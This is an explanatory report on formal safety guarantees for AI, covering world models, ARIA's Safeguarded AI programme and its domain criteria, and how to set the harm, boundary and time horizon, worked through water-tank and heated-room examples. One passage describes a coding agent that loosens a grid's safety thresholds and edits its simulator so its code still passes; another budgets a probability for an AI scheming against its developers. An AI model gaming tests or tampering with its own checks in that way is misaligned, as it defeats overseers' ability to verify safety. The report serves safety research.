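# How to judge whether a domain can be modelled well enough for formal AI safety guarantees

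## Guarantees relative to a model and the published criteria for choosing a domain

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for letting AI systems act in the world only where a mathematical proof shows that the results stay within agreed limits. An AI system, say one that balances an electricity grid, proposes an action. A separate mechanism looks for a proof that the action is safe enough, and the action goes ahead only if it finds one. The name comes from a May 2024 framework paper. One large attempt to put the idea into practice is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body.

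David Dalrymple, the programme's first director, argued for it in a founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (2024). Dalrymple objected that the usual ways of testing AI systems can find faults but cannot show that there are none. An evaluation tests a model on a finite set of questions, and a clean result is weak evidence about questions outside the set. Red-teaming, in which skilled people try to provoke bad behaviour, has the same limit, because people cannot try everything. Dalrymple wanted a statement that holds for every starting condition in an infinite family.

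Only a proof can provide a formal guarantee, and a proof applies to a mathematical model. To prove that a controller will not black out a city, someone must first model how the grid behaves, and the proof is only as reliable as that model. So anyone who wants a guarantee for a grid or a supply chain has to find out whether people can model that domain well enough.

### The three parts, in a heated room

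Take a room with an electric heater and a controller that decides every ten minutes whether the heater is on. The landlord wants the room to stay between 18 and 22 °C.

The safety specification is that wish written as a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable. Here it is 18 ≤ T ≤ 22 at every step, where T is the temperature. Many specifications limit the probability of a harm instead of ruling it out. Dalrymple's example is a probability below 1 in 10,000 that the AI system harms someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.

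The world model is a mathematical description of how the relevant part of the world changes in response to the system's actions. Suppose that in ten minutes the heater adds 0.5 °C, and that the room loses somewhere between 0.1 and 0.3 °C through its walls and windows. Then

T(next) = T + 0.5u − d,

where u is 1 if the heater is on and 0 if it is off, and d is the heat loss, anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3.

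The verifier is the procedure that checks whether the system meets the specification in the world model. Suppose the controller switches the heater on below 19 °C and off at 19 °C or above, and the room starts between 18.7 and 19.4 °C. Below 19 °C, the heater is on and the room gains between 0.2 and 0.4 °C, so the next temperature is between 18.9 and 19.4 °C. At 19 °C or above, the heater is off and the room loses between 0.1 and 0.3 °C, so the next temperature is between 18.7 and 19.3 °C. In both cases the temperature stays between 18.7 and 19.4 °C, so the same argument applies to every later step. The system therefore always meets the specification in the model, with some margin.

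In this example, the verifier is a paragraph of arithmetic. If the controller were a large neural network, finding the proof would be much harder, and Dalrymple's plan was for AI systems to search for it. They would produce a certificate, a record of the argument that a small, thoroughly checked program can confirm. Nobody would then have to trust the AI that found the proof, though they would still have to trust the figures 0.1 and 0.3.

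### What the model leaves open

The state of a system is the set of quantities that, together with future inputs, determine what it can do next. In the model above, the state is a single number, T, but a real room's behaviour also depends on other quantities, such as the temperature of its walls. If the walls are still cold after a week without heating, the air loses heat faster than it would at the same temperature in a room with warm walls. The modeller can add the wall temperature to the state, or leave it out and make the range for d wide enough to cover cold walls.

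The heat loss d is a disturbance, an input that the controller does not choose. Common disturbances are weather, customer demand and component failures. The model gives a range for d without probabilities. This is called nondeterminism, which means that the modeller treats an unknown as a set of possibilities and the proof must hold for all of them.

Probabilities are useful when they are available. Suppose the landlord believes that d has a one-in-a-million probability of leaving its range at each step. A year has 52,560 ten-minute steps, so the chance of any breach in a year is at most about 5.3%. That is a good guarantee if the one-in-a-million figure is right. But to support that figure from records alone, at 95% confidence and assuming independent steps, the landlord would need about 57 years of readings without a breach. Dalrymple gives a more basic reason for keeping nondeterminism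 in the modelling language, which is that some sets of possibilities have no probability measure. The programme therefore aimed for models that could represent both probabilistic and nondeterministic uncertainty.

A model is a sound over-approximation if it allows everything the real system can do, and perhaps more. If the real losses run from 0.12 to 0.27, the range from 0.1 to 0.3 includes all of them, plus some that never happen. The extra losses do no harm, because a controller that is safe against every loss in the range is safe against the real ones. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a defence by a co-author of the framework paper, relies heavily on this point. A model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact, and accuracy matters most for a safety proof. For the same reason, the modeller does not need a complete measurement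 of the initial state, only a range that contains it.

The surplus can also prevent a proof. Widening the range for d to between 0.1 and 0.6 breaks the proof, because the model then allows the room to cool by 0.1 °C per step with the heater on. The real room is as safe as before, but nobody can prove it from this model. The defence covers this problem less fully, and many domains will run into it. Almost anyone can write a sound model of a supply chain by allowing anything to happen, but it is difficult to find limits that are wide enough to be true and still narrow enough to prove something.

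### Abstract and operational guarantees

What the arithmetic established about the heated room is an abstract guarantee, a proved statement about the model only. The landlord wants an operational guarantee, which is the same statement about the real room. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, define the link between the two in a survey of research on cyber-physical systems, meaning physical equipment under the control of software. They write m for the model and x for the material that engineers prepare in advance, such as training data. The real system is w and its environment during operation is e. An assumption A is a condition on all four together, and the relation is

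(m, x satisfy the abstract guarantee) and (w, e, m, x satisfy A) ⇒ (w, e satisfy the operational guarantee).

The verifier deals with the first bracket. Everything else in a safety case is about the second.

The heated room needs at least five assumptions: the heat loss stays between 0.1 and 0.3, the heater delivers 0.5, the thermometer is right, the controller acts every ten minutes, and the room starts between 18.7 and 19.4 °C. If somebody leaves a window open in January and the loss rises to 0.8, the room cools by 0.3 °C per step even with the heater on, and falls from 18.7 to below 18 °C within half an hour. The proof is still correct, but its second bracket has failed, so the abstract guarantee no longer helps the person in the room.

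Li and colleagues reviewed 104 papers from 2014 to 2024 and extracted 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They counted an assumption only if it was falsifiable, which excluded statements such as "the environment behaves reasonably". Readers of a safety case could apply the same rule. Li and colleagues found that researchers often underspecify assumptions about sensing and perception, and seldom state assumptions about neural networks. Safety guarantees often hold only from a declared set of starting conditions, as the guarantee for the room does.

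These findings describe what researchers write down, not how deployed systems fail. The survey also leaves out work on security and on human interaction with such systems, where one would expect to find the assumptions about people, so if anything its count makes the field look better than it is.

A runtime monitor, a program that checks during operation whether the proof's assumptions still hold, gives some protection. In the room, it would compare each fall in temperature with what the model allows and raise an alarm when the window opens. The monitor only detects that the guarantee has lapsed, so keeping the room safe also requires a safe fallback, such as a second heater. Researchers disagree about how closely models can match reality, largely because they disagree about what counts as evidence that a simulator is accurate.

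The word "guarantee" also covers results of different strength, and *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* distinguishes three kinds. The first is a proof that settles a yes-or-no question, for instance that two subsystems never run at the same time. The second is a proof of a firm bound on a probability, such as at most a 1% chance that a component exceeds 15 °C. The third shows only that an estimate would approach a correct bound if the computation ran for long enough, without showing how far off the estimate is now. In a revision of the programme thesis, Dalrymple broadened the research to include estimates of this third kind, provided they involve adversarial training. Readers told that a domain has a "guarantee" should ask which kind it is.

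### Six levels of world model

World models differ in how much reason they give anyone to believe the assumptions. The 2024 framework paper has a scale for this, ordered by how much safety each kind of model would plausibly provide if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no explicit world model. Assumptions about the world sit unstated in the AI system's training data and design.
- Level 1: the world model is a trained black-box simulator, a neural network that predicts what happens next and that nobody can read.
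- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates probabilistic causal models, which describe what causes what and how often. People can test it by checking whether it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: the world model is one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full, whoever or whatever drafted them.
- Level 4: the model comes with a formal proof that it is a sound abstraction of fundamental physical laws.
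- Level 5: there is no particular world model, because the proof holds in all possible worlds.

Level 0 gives no guarantee in the framework's sense, since there is nothing to prove anything about. An abstract guarantee is possible from level 1 upwards, but at level 1 the operational guarantee depends on a neural network being right in exactly the situations that matter, with no list of assumptions to check. Level 2 allows some checking from outside. Level 3 is the lowest level at which a person can go through the assumptions one at a time and object to any of them, and it seems the sensible minimum for a domain where lives or large sums of money are at stake.

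It is also roughly where ARIA's programme aimed. Dalrymple required that teams of humans audit the models and that humans be able to understand the modelling language. The equation for the heated room would be at level 3 once a heating engineer had checked it. To reach level 4, somebody would have to derive the 0.1 and the 0.3 from the physics of the walls. Level 5 suits statements about a program's own inputs and outputs. It is of little use where the harm is physical, because for any switch there is a possible world in which flipping it sets off an explosion.

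### The seven criteria

The most explicit published attempt to say which domains suit this approach is a list of seven criteria in Dalrymple's thesis. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024), the call for proposals of August 2024, repeats the list with small changes. ARIA was looking for areas where a team could show results within the programme's four years, so the criteria are not a general theory of what can be modelled. The classification in the right-hand column below was added for this report.

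| Criterion | What it requires | Mainly about |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Scalability | The problem comes in a range of sizes, from simple to complex | Modelling and computation |
| (b) Known in principle | Scientists broadly agree on how the thing works and can measure it in enough detail | Modelling |
| (c) Predictable in principle | Small differences in starting conditions do not swamp the forecast | Modelling |
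| (d) Need for high trust | Unreliability is what keeps AI out of the domain at present | Adoption |
| (e) Absence of bias | Systemic bias is absent from the data and language models, or the team has a plan for it | Modelling, partly adoption |
| (f) Large-scale relevance | Success would be worth a great deal of money | Value |
| (g) Existing baseline | Operators already handle large cases somehow, if only roughly or at high cost | Value, partly modelling |

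Criterion (b) matters most. It combines two questions, whether the science is settled and whether anyone can take the measurements, and a domain can pass on one and fail on the other. ARIA prefers domains that are hard because "there's just a lot of moving parts", such as a big grid. A disease that nobody understands is a poor fit, because a bigger computer will not help.

Scalability is mostly a technical matter, although it looks like a commercial one. Dalrymple describes five sizes of problem: almost trivial, tricky but tractable, useful but routine, at the edge of present practice, and so large that success would change the field. A team can use this range to measure how the effort needed for a proof grows before it promises anything about the largest problems. This does not show whether the model is true at any size.

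The entry on bias is harder to classify. It bears on whether the world model is right, because it concerns the data and language models that help to build it, but also on whether the people affected would accept the result. Dalrymple notes that even a fully transparent model has free parameters, and that in areas such as crime these can carry bias that is hard to notice.

The need for high trust can work against the modelling criteria. A domain has that need because mistakes there have serious consequences, which call for tight limits on the probability of harm. Tight limits need a better model, so the seriousness of mistakes makes a guarantee both more worthwhile and harder to get. The list of criteria includes no way to weigh the need for trust against the difficulty of modelling.

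The thesis sets the minimum value at hundreds of millions of pounds a year, and the call sets it at billions in total. Neither figure affects whether a proof would hold. The existing baseline is mainly there to give evaluators something to compare a new system with, but an operator who already runs the system by other means probably also has records to fit a model to, and perhaps a controller to fall back on.

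The list omits two important features. One is that the AI system's actions should be bounded. The heater has two settings, and its effect on the room has a physical maximum. An AI system that ran the building by writing to contractors and ordering parts could meet all seven criteria, but its possible effects would have no obvious limit, and no one could write down a set that was sure to contain them.

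The other is that the domain should contain little strategic behaviour, in which people, firms or other AI agents change what they do in response to the controller's rule to serve their own aims. A tenant who wants a warmer room and has worked out the rule can wrap the thermometer in a cold cloth. If it then reads 4 degrees low, the heater stays on until the room is at 23 °C or more, above the landlord's limit. Years of records on that thermometer's accuracy would not reveal this risk, because nobody had a reason to tamper with it before the controller was installed. Dalrymple did have strategic agents in mind, since the thesis's list of modelling languages to unify includes two from game theory, open games and mean-field games. But a modeller can write down a game without knowing how the players will play it, and the criteria do not screen for strategic behaviour.

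### The domains, and what became of them

Dalrymple named four possible early demonstrations: balancing electricity grids, managing supply chains, optimising clinical trials, and allocating radio beams and subchannels in 5G mobile networks. By August 2024 the call had twenty headings. The additions included bioreactors that produce vaccines and drugs, chemical plants, water and wastewater systems, construction scheduling and personalised school curricula. Both lists included medical devices, aircraft, epidemiology, robots in human environments, weather prediction and the planning of research.

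Some of these domains are a poor fit for the criteria printed just above them. Weather is a standard example of sensitivity to initial conditions. Research planning concerns discoveries that nobody has made yet, which is hard to reconcile with "known in principle". ARIA described the headings as areas it was exploring, so a domain's presence on the list is not evidence that it met the criteria.

ARIA deliberately left out software verification. It considered the area highly suitable for a simplified version of the method, because a program's specification needs to mention little of the outside world. It excluded software because the AI community already thought such work possible and valuable, and ARIA exists to change what people think possible.

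The plan was to fund about ten pilot teams with £5.4 million until the end of March 2026. They would draft models and specifications by hand, gather data and simulators, and work out what customers needed. Two to four teams would then share a second phase of a little over £8 million and build something an operator could use.

The second phase never opened. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple explained that the programme had just abandoned its plan to fund a dedicated machine-learning team because general AI models had improved faster than expected and would probably soon have the needed abilities anyway. The money went into tools for modelling and proof instead. ARIA then reviewed the applications work too. According to the programme page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, there will be no second call for cyber-physical applications,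 and existing pilots will run to their scheduled end, with extensions possible for a few. The programme has shifted to cybersecurity, making software its main focus, although software was left out in 2024 because it was already too well accepted. The page lists eight cybersecurity projects that share £22 million.

ARIA's reasons are mostly about AI and the state of the world. The physical demonstrations were meant to show a safer way to release powerful AI than a general-purpose chat service. That purpose assumed that developers might not make high-risk AI openly available, and ARIA judged that events had proved this wrong. Cybersecurity was also where the need was most urgent. In the interview, Dalrymple added that the programme had to have an effect sooner because there was less time before AI changes society, and that feedback comes much faster in information technology.

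ARIA does not say here that grids, supply chains or clinical trials had proved impossible to model, or that the pilots had shown the opposite, so the episode is weak evidence either way. Only the remark about feedback concerns the domains themselves. A team that verifies a firewall can test it by attacking it the same afternoon, whereas a team with a model of a grid may have to wait for a hard winter to learn whether its limits on demand were right. That makes a physical domain slower and more expensive to check, but it doesn't mean the domain can't be modelled.

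Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a second version of the thesis in May 2026. *Safeguarded AI* starts with cybersecurity and keeps the physical domains for later, once the tools have matured. Its appendix of possible applications still includes energy dispatch, supply chains, telecommunications networks, clinical trials and bioreactors. The programme is due to end in late 2027, and Ammann leaves open whether there will be another call for applications before then.

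## Setting the boundary, the harm and the time horizon

An industry is too big a unit to assess. Dalrymple listed four different problems under energy: real-time power dispatch, demand forecasting, keeping network models up to date as people install solar panels, and long-term planning of transmission lines. A dispatch controller can black out a city in seconds, through equipment that engineers understand well. A bad transmission plan does its damage over decades, and how much depends on what people build and where they move, so a model that is good enough for dispatch could be useless for planning.

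It makes more sense to assess a single task, with a stated harm, boundary and time horizon, than a whole domain. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) defines a guarantee in a way that requires the world model to cover all potential future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the safety specification. The specification therefore determines how much of the world the model has to include, and nobody could meet the requirement without that limit. The harm has to be named first, because until then nobody can tell which effects are relevant.

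The procedure has five steps:

1. Name the harm.
2. Try to write it as a condition on quantities in the model.
3. Trace every causal path from the AI system's actions to the harm.
4. Cut the boundary where the links across it are weak or have a known limit.
5. Fix the horizon, which is the length of time the guarantee covers.

A bad result at one step often sends the assessor back to an earlier one.

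### Harms that fit in a model

For a water tank that holds 1,000 litres, the harm is an overflow and the specification is V ≤ 1,000, where V is the volume of water, in litres, that the tank would have to hold. Two inspectors with a gauge would agree on whether the tank had overflowed.

Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump, and harm means leaving the patient worse off. This definition needs a baseline, which could be the patient's condition yesterday or their condition if a nurse were in charge. Keeping blood sugar low protects the patient's eyes over the years but raises the risk of a collapse this afternoon, and sensible doctors weigh the two differently. Dalrymple and colleagues concede that harm is a vague predicate, and that in some cases people dispute whether anyone was harmed.

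One option is to use a proxy for the harm, such as whether blood sugar stays between 4 and 10 mmol/L. A proxy can track the harm well in ordinary use but stop doing so once a system optimises for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Another option is a conservative condition, which is sufficient for safety but not necessary. A limit of two units of insulin in any hour might be enough to prevent overdoses, but a pump that delivers nothing also satisfies it, and the patient could die. The assessor has to replace "worse off" with a list of particular harms and state which ones are missing.

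Some of the framework paper's own examples fail at this step. For a medical diagnosis agent, the specification is precise diagnoses and effective treatment, and the world model is a model of the human body, but neither states a condition that a verifier could check.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method from safety engineering, helps here by separating losses, which are the outcomes people care about, from hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, use the example of a nuclear plant. Deaths in a nearby city depend partly on the wind, which the engineers do not control. They can control the hazard, which is the release of radioactive material, and a specification that forbids any release needs no model of the wind. Leveson and Thomas also warn against describing a hazard as "unsafe", since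 this only postpones defining it.

### Harm compared with doing nothing

Dalrymple's example specification, which limits the probability of harm to 1 in 10,000, is a comparison between two courses of events. In slightly simplified notation:

E over ω ∼ Ω [ ∃v: Harmed(v, M(AI, ω)) ∧ ¬Harmed(v, M(nothing, ω)) ] < 10⁻⁴

Here ω is one complete set of values for the unknowns, such as the weather and component failures. M(AI, ω) is what happens in the world model with the AI system in control, and M(nothing, ω) is what happens if it does nothing. The bracket is 1 if at least one person v is harmed in the first case but not in the second, and 0 otherwise. E averages the bracket over all possible ω, which gives an expected frequency.

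Suppose a team runs the model for 100,000 values of ω. With no action from the AI system, someone comes to harm in 400 of them. With the AI system in control, someone comes to harm in 31, but in 20 of those the same people would have come to harm anyway. Only the other 11 count, and 11 in 100,000 is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, so the system fails, even though it reduced the harmful cases from 400 to 31. The formula does not subtract the harms that the system prevents. It also counts a case with one sprained ankle the same as a case with a thousand deaths. *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) addresses that gap by dealing with severity, probability and totals across people.

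The choice of baseline matters even more. If the baseline is a grid whose only controller does nothing, the grid may collapse and harm everyone who depends on it. A controller that blacks out the city would then pass, because everyone it harms would also have been harmed under the baseline. A better baseline is the present practice of the grid's human operators, which *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) uses as the starting point in its grid example, but this requires modelling the operators as well.

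Harm is also hard to define. Suppose the AI system floods a cellar that a burst pipe would have flooded an hour later. The system did harm on a causal account, because it caused the flood, but not on a counterfactual account, because the owner would have been no better off without it. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) sets out both accounts. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) report that no earlier definition handles all the known examples. They define harm by comparing the outcome with a default level of well-being and identifying what caused the difference.

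For most engineering tasks it is simpler to avoid the comparison. V ≤ 1,000 counts every overflow against the controller, whatever the cause, and the model has to be right about only one course of events. A comparison requires it to be right about two, and nobody ever observes the one in which the AI system did nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) argues for building counterfactual reasoning into AI systems but concedes that such systems would still be vulnerable to errors in the model.

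### Tracing the paths

Once the losses and hazards are clear, STPA analysts draw the system as a set of control loops, showing who or what gives each command and what feedback they receive. They then ask how each command could lead to a hazard and why that might happen, including when every component works as designed.

Leveson and Thomas give an example from the coast of Washington state, where a car rental company fitted its cars with an anti-theft device that disabled a car if it moved with the engine off. Parked cars on a ferry move with their engines off, so the device disabled the rental cars and they could not drive off. The ferry system stopped until enough tow trucks arrived. An analysis of the device that was limited to the car would have missed this problem.

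They also describe an aircraft battery whose maker had estimated that a cell would vent once in 10 million flight hours. In 2013 two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks. Fans and valves were supposed to clear the smoke, but the battery fault also shut down the unit that powered the valves. Multiplying the chance of a battery fault by the chance of a valve failure would have given far too low a probability of both happening, because the battery fault caused the valve failure.

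Leveson and Thomas, the leading advocates of STPA, report that in every comparison it found all the scenarios that older methods found, and many more. But even a method that finds more scenarios cannot show that it has found them all. Dalrymple saw the same weakness in red-teaming. The proof has it too, because the verifier covers every case in the model but cannot cover scenarios that people failed to find and include.

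When the specification limits the probability of harm, the paths to that harm also have to share the limit. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for an AI agent that writes code for a company called RobotCorp. The safety case limits the probability of harm without human malice to 1 in 20,000, half for mistakes and half for scheming, in which the AI deliberately works against its developers. Scheming can do harm through the product code or through the company's own systems. The draft leaves open how to divide the scheming limit between these two paths, but its claim about product code already uses the full 1 in 40,000, which leaves nothing for the company's own systems unless that figure is lowered.

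### Where a cut is legitimate

Most paths lead outside any boundary that a team could realistically model. Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave the classic account of when one can study part of a system by itself. He called a system nearly decomposable if the interactions within its parts are much stronger than those between them. *Complex systems* (2011) quotes his two main findings, that in the short run each part behaves approximately independently of the others, and that in the long run it depends on them only in an aggregate way. He gave the example of heat in a building, which flows quickly between the cubicles in a room and slowly between rooms.

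A proof also needs the effects from outside the boundary to be small enough for the controller to handle, as the heated room from the previous section shows. Suppose the room next door is between 10 and 25 °C, and each degree of difference between the rooms changes the heated room's temperature by 0.005 °C per ten-minute step. While the heated room is between 18 and 22 °C, it can lose at most 0.06 °C per step to its neighbour, or gain at most 0.035 °C. The modeller can therefore leave the neighbour out and widen the range for heat loss from 0.1–0.3 to 0.065–0.36 °C per step. The same controller then keeps the room between 18.64 and 19.44 °C, so the proof still holds. If someone props open a connecting door and the change per degree of difference rises to 0.05 °C per step, the heated room can lose 0.6 °C per step to its neighbour, which is more than the heater supplies. The proof then fails,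 and the boundary has to include both rooms.

A cut is legitimate if the modeller can limit everything that crosses it for the whole time horizon, and the proof still holds when anything within that limit is treated as a disturbance. This test differs from Simon's. A modeller may be able to cut at a cable that carries a great deal of power between two grids if the cable's rating caps the flow. A link that is weak on average is a bad place to cut if its maximum is unknown.

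*The architecture of complexity*, a critical commentary on Simon's paper, stresses connections that cut across the hierarchy, which Simon hoped would matter less. The rental cars had such a connection. *Simon on complexity* (2013) adds that non-linearity makes it hard to separate the influences of connected subsystems, since a small input can have a large effect. Both objections are reasons to distrust a boundary that rests on a link having looked weak so far, but neither rules out a boundary with a proved limit on the influence across it.

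### When the harm is outside

A narrow boundary can make almost any task look suitable. For example, the water tank might have an inflow of 0 to 30 litres a minute and a drain that removes 40. A controller checks the volume once a minute, opening the drain at 900 litres or above and closing it below 900. If the tank starts below 900, the volume can never pass 930, and the proof takes two lines. But the drain empties into a yard whose gully carries away only 20 litres a minute, so the yard floods whenever the drain stays open for long. The specification still holds, because the boundary is the tank wall and the yard is outside it.

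If the boundary includes the yard, the drain can run at no more than 20 litres a minute. At full inflow the tank then gains 10 litres a minute, so a tank that starts at 600 litres fills in 40 minutes. Unless someone changes the plumbing, we can justify only a much weaker guarantee.

Marklund and colleagues describe a more worrying version, in which a very capable coding agent maintains the software for an energy grid and is rewarded for reducing outages and passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns that happen when a sensor reading crosses a threshold. The agent loosens the thresholds, which reduces outages, and then edits the simulator so that its code still passes. The boundary excludes the damage the thresholds were meant to prevent and includes the simulator, which the agent should not have been able to change.

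An assessor can check for this by asking where the harm would move if the specification were met perfectly, which for the tank is the yard.

### Fixing the horizon

Dalrymple's formula sets a limit of 10⁻⁴ but gives no time period. If the limit applies to each day separately, and the days are independent, the chance of at least one harm in a year is about 3.6%. To keep the chance for the whole year below 10⁻⁴, the daily limit must be below about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷. Errors in the model also add up over time, as they did in the heated room.

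A guarantee is easier to give over a short horizon. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest running an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. But its actions during that period can cause harm later. For example, a controller whose guarantee ends at midnight could meet the evening's demand by emptying every battery on the grid, leaving nothing for the morning. The horizon therefore has to be long enough to cover the slowest path to the harm, or the specification needs a condition on the final state, such as batteries at least half full. The horizon also can't extend further than anyone can predict, which in some domains is too short to cover the slowest path.

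### Whether ambiguity makes specification impossible

Young (2025) argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that no specification can fully capture an ambiguous outside concept such as harm. He treats the true answer as a random variable O with entropy H(O), the average number of bits needed to determine it. The specification is a variable I, and the mutual information I(O; I) is the number of bits it provides about O. His theorem is that I(O; I) < H(O) whenever H(O) > 0.

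The strict inequality cannot hold in general. If O is the result of a fair coin toss and the specification records the result, both sides equal one bit. The inequality is strict only if some uncertainty about O remains once the specification is known. Young derives that uncertainty from the premise that the concept is external and ambiguous, so the theorem comes close to restating its premise. The premise is plausible for a concept like "worse off" but false for "the tank overflows".

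Even where the premise holds, a guarantee may not need the missing bits. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes, of which 60 are clearly harmless, 30 are clearly harmful and 10 are disputed, each with even odds of being harmful. A cautious specification permits 50 of the harmless outcomes and forbids everything else. It provides about 0.49 of the 0.93 bits in O, or 53% on the ratio that Young proposes as a measure of alignment. It permits no harm, but it also forbids ten clearly harmless outcomes. A cautious specification for an insulin pump could forbid a much larger share of harmless outcomes, because few doses are clearly harmless for every patient.

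Marklund and colleagues make a stronger argument about an agent that knows its environment and maximises a fixed objective. They prove that a safe objective must contain at least D/p bits of information about what the designer wants. D measures, in bits, how far the safety threshold lies above the result of optimising a random objective, and p is the best average chance of bringing about any one chosen outcome. If the threshold is 0.5, optimising a random objective gives 0.01 and p is one in a million, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 290 kilobytes. They expect real cases to need far more, with terabytes to describe one outcome and perhaps billions of outcomes to list.

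The proof by Marklund and colleagues assumes that learning the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of any other. That assumption fails for the tank, where a single threshold determines the value of every possible volume. They extend the result to groups of outcomes that share a value, but "no overflow" is one such group, and a competent controller with an adequate drain can reach it almost every time, so p is close to 1 and the bound falls to a few bits. The bound remains a serious obstacle for the coding agent on the grid, which can rewrite almost anything. A verifier that only blocks actions differs from an objective to maximise, but an AI system that searches hard for actions that pass will also find the gaps in a specification. Marklund and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, an agent with suitably limited capabilities can improve on the starting point even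 with a rough objective.

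## Checking whether the dynamics are known

After fixing the harm, the boundary and the horizon, the assessor has to examine the model's dynamics, which are the rules for how the quantities inside the boundary change over time. Under Dalrymple's criteria, scientists should broadly agree on how the domain works, and small differences in starting conditions should not overwhelm the forecast. A domain can pass one of these tests and fail the other. Meteorologists know the physics of the atmosphere well, for example, but their forecasts for a particular day are of little use three weeks ahead.

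### Four kinds of knowledge

An engineer's claim to know how a system behaves may rest on a definition, a law of nature, measurements or a pattern in past data. Most models combine all four, which fail in different ways.

An accounting identity is an equation that is true by definition. For example, a warehouse's closing stock equals its opening stock plus receipts minus issues, where "issues" includes everything that leaves, even by theft. The records can still be incomplete. If thieves take 30 boxes and nobody notices, the ledger shows 30 boxes that are not there.

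A physical law, such as the conservation of energy, has survived a great many tests, but it holds only under certain conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that the best theories in physics are completely accurate within certain domains, and they propose that the specification require the system to stay within those domains. They also concede that deriving a model from fundamental physics takes an immense amount of computation. In practice, engineers use simplified laws, each with its own conditions. A computer chip follows the rules of digital logic only while its transistors behave as designed, and attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the hardware. One method is to read the same memory cells repeatedly until bits in neighbouring cells flip.

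A closure relation is an empirical rule for a term that a law or identity leaves undetermined. An engineer knows from conservation of mass that leaked water is no longer in the pipe, but has to measure how much leaks at a given pressure. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* gives a good example, Google DeepMind's table-tennis robot, which learned to play entirely in simulation. The hardest part to model was the contact between the ball and the soft rubber of the bat. The team represented it with three extra springs, fitted to data, and the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. But nobody has proved a limit on the error of those springs, and a closure relation can fail when conditions move outside the range of the measurements, for instance when the rubber wears out.

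A fitted regularity is a pattern in past data that nobody has derived from anything else, such as a peak in water demand at seven in the morning. It fails when whatever produced the pattern changes, and the pattern itself gives no warning. Fitted regularities can still be extremely accurate. Neural networks trained on about 40 years of weather data now rival the best physics-based forecasts. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes such networks trained to predict earlier weather from later weather, one of which was skilful up to 6.5 days into the past. This should be practically impossible, because friction and mixing in the atmosphere destroy the traces of earlier states, and the physical equations become unstable when run in reverse. The networks can do it because their training data leave out the smallest and fastest motions. Networks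 of this type also do badly on extremes without precedent in the data, which are often the events a safety case is about.

Scientific laws are useful in the domains where they exist. About 25% of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and Dalrymple and colleagues credit a deeper theory of civil engineering with cutting the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade. Better steel and regular inspection presumably helped too.

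### A water tank in hourly steps

Suppose an AI system controls the pump that fills a town's water tank. The specification is that the volume V must stay between 200 and 900 m³. Each hour,

V(next) = V + P − D − L,

where P is the water the pump delivers, D is the town's demand and L is leakage, all in cubic metres.

| Part of the model | Value per hour | Kind of knowledge | What could make it false |
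|---|---|---|---|
| Balance equation | | Physical law (conservation of mass) | A pipe that the modeller left out |
| Pump, P | 0 or 120 | Closure relation, from tests of the pump | Wear, a power cut |
| Demand, D | 40 to 100 | Fitted regularity, from meter records | A fire, a heatwave |
| Leakage, L | 0 to 5 | Closure relation, from pressure tests | A burst main |

The balance equation is the most certain part of the model, but it is almost useless by itself. If the tank holds 500 m³ now and the pump is the only inflow, the volume an hour later cannot be 700 m³. It could still be 620, 380 or zero, because some combination of P, D and L gives each of those volumes. Like every identity and conservation law, the equation rules out impossible states but predicts nothing until somebody puts limits on the other terms.

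With the limits in the table, the total outflow is between 40 and 105 m³ an hour. If the pump is off, the volume V can fall by as much as 105 m³ in the next hour, so the pump can safely stay off only if V − 105 is at least 200 m³. The rule is therefore to run the pump when V is at or below 305 m³ and turn it off when V is above that.

To prove that the rule keeps the limits, take any volume between 200 and 900:

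- At or below 305, the pump is on and the tank gains between 15 and 80. The next volume is between 215 and 385.
- Above 305, the pump is off and the tank loses between 40 and 105. The next volume is above 200 and at most 860.

Either way, the tank is within its limits an hour later, and the same argument applies to the next hour. If the ranges hold at every moment, and not just on average over the hour, the volume only rises or only falls between readings, so it stays within the limits throughout the hour.

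Thousands of people draw water from the tank, but the model represents their demand only as a range from 40 to 100, so the proof doesn't require a demand forecast. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this use of nondeterminism for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both readably and accurately.

Now a warehouse catches fire, and the fire brigade's hoses raise demand to 160. The last reading was 306 m³, so the pump is off. With leakage at 5, the volume an hour later is 306 − 165 = 141, well below the limit. The balance equation and the proof are still correct, but the claim that demand never exceeds 100 was false. It rested on years of meter readings that happened not to include a big fire.

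A better rule cannot solve this completely. Even with the pump on, the tank loses 45 m³ an hour during a fire, so a full tank would reach its lower limit in under 16 hours. To restore the guarantee, the modeller has to add knowledge about fires. If fires last at most four hours, at least 12 hours pass between them, and the tank starts with at least 380 m³, then switching the pump on at or below 500 m³ is enough. In the worst case, a fire starts when the pump is off and the volume is just above 500 m³. The tank loses 165 m³ in the first hour and 45 m³ in each of the next three, for a total of 300 m³, which leaves just over 200 m³. In the next 12 hours without a fire, it regains at least 180 m³, which is the most it could lose in another fire with the pump running throughout.

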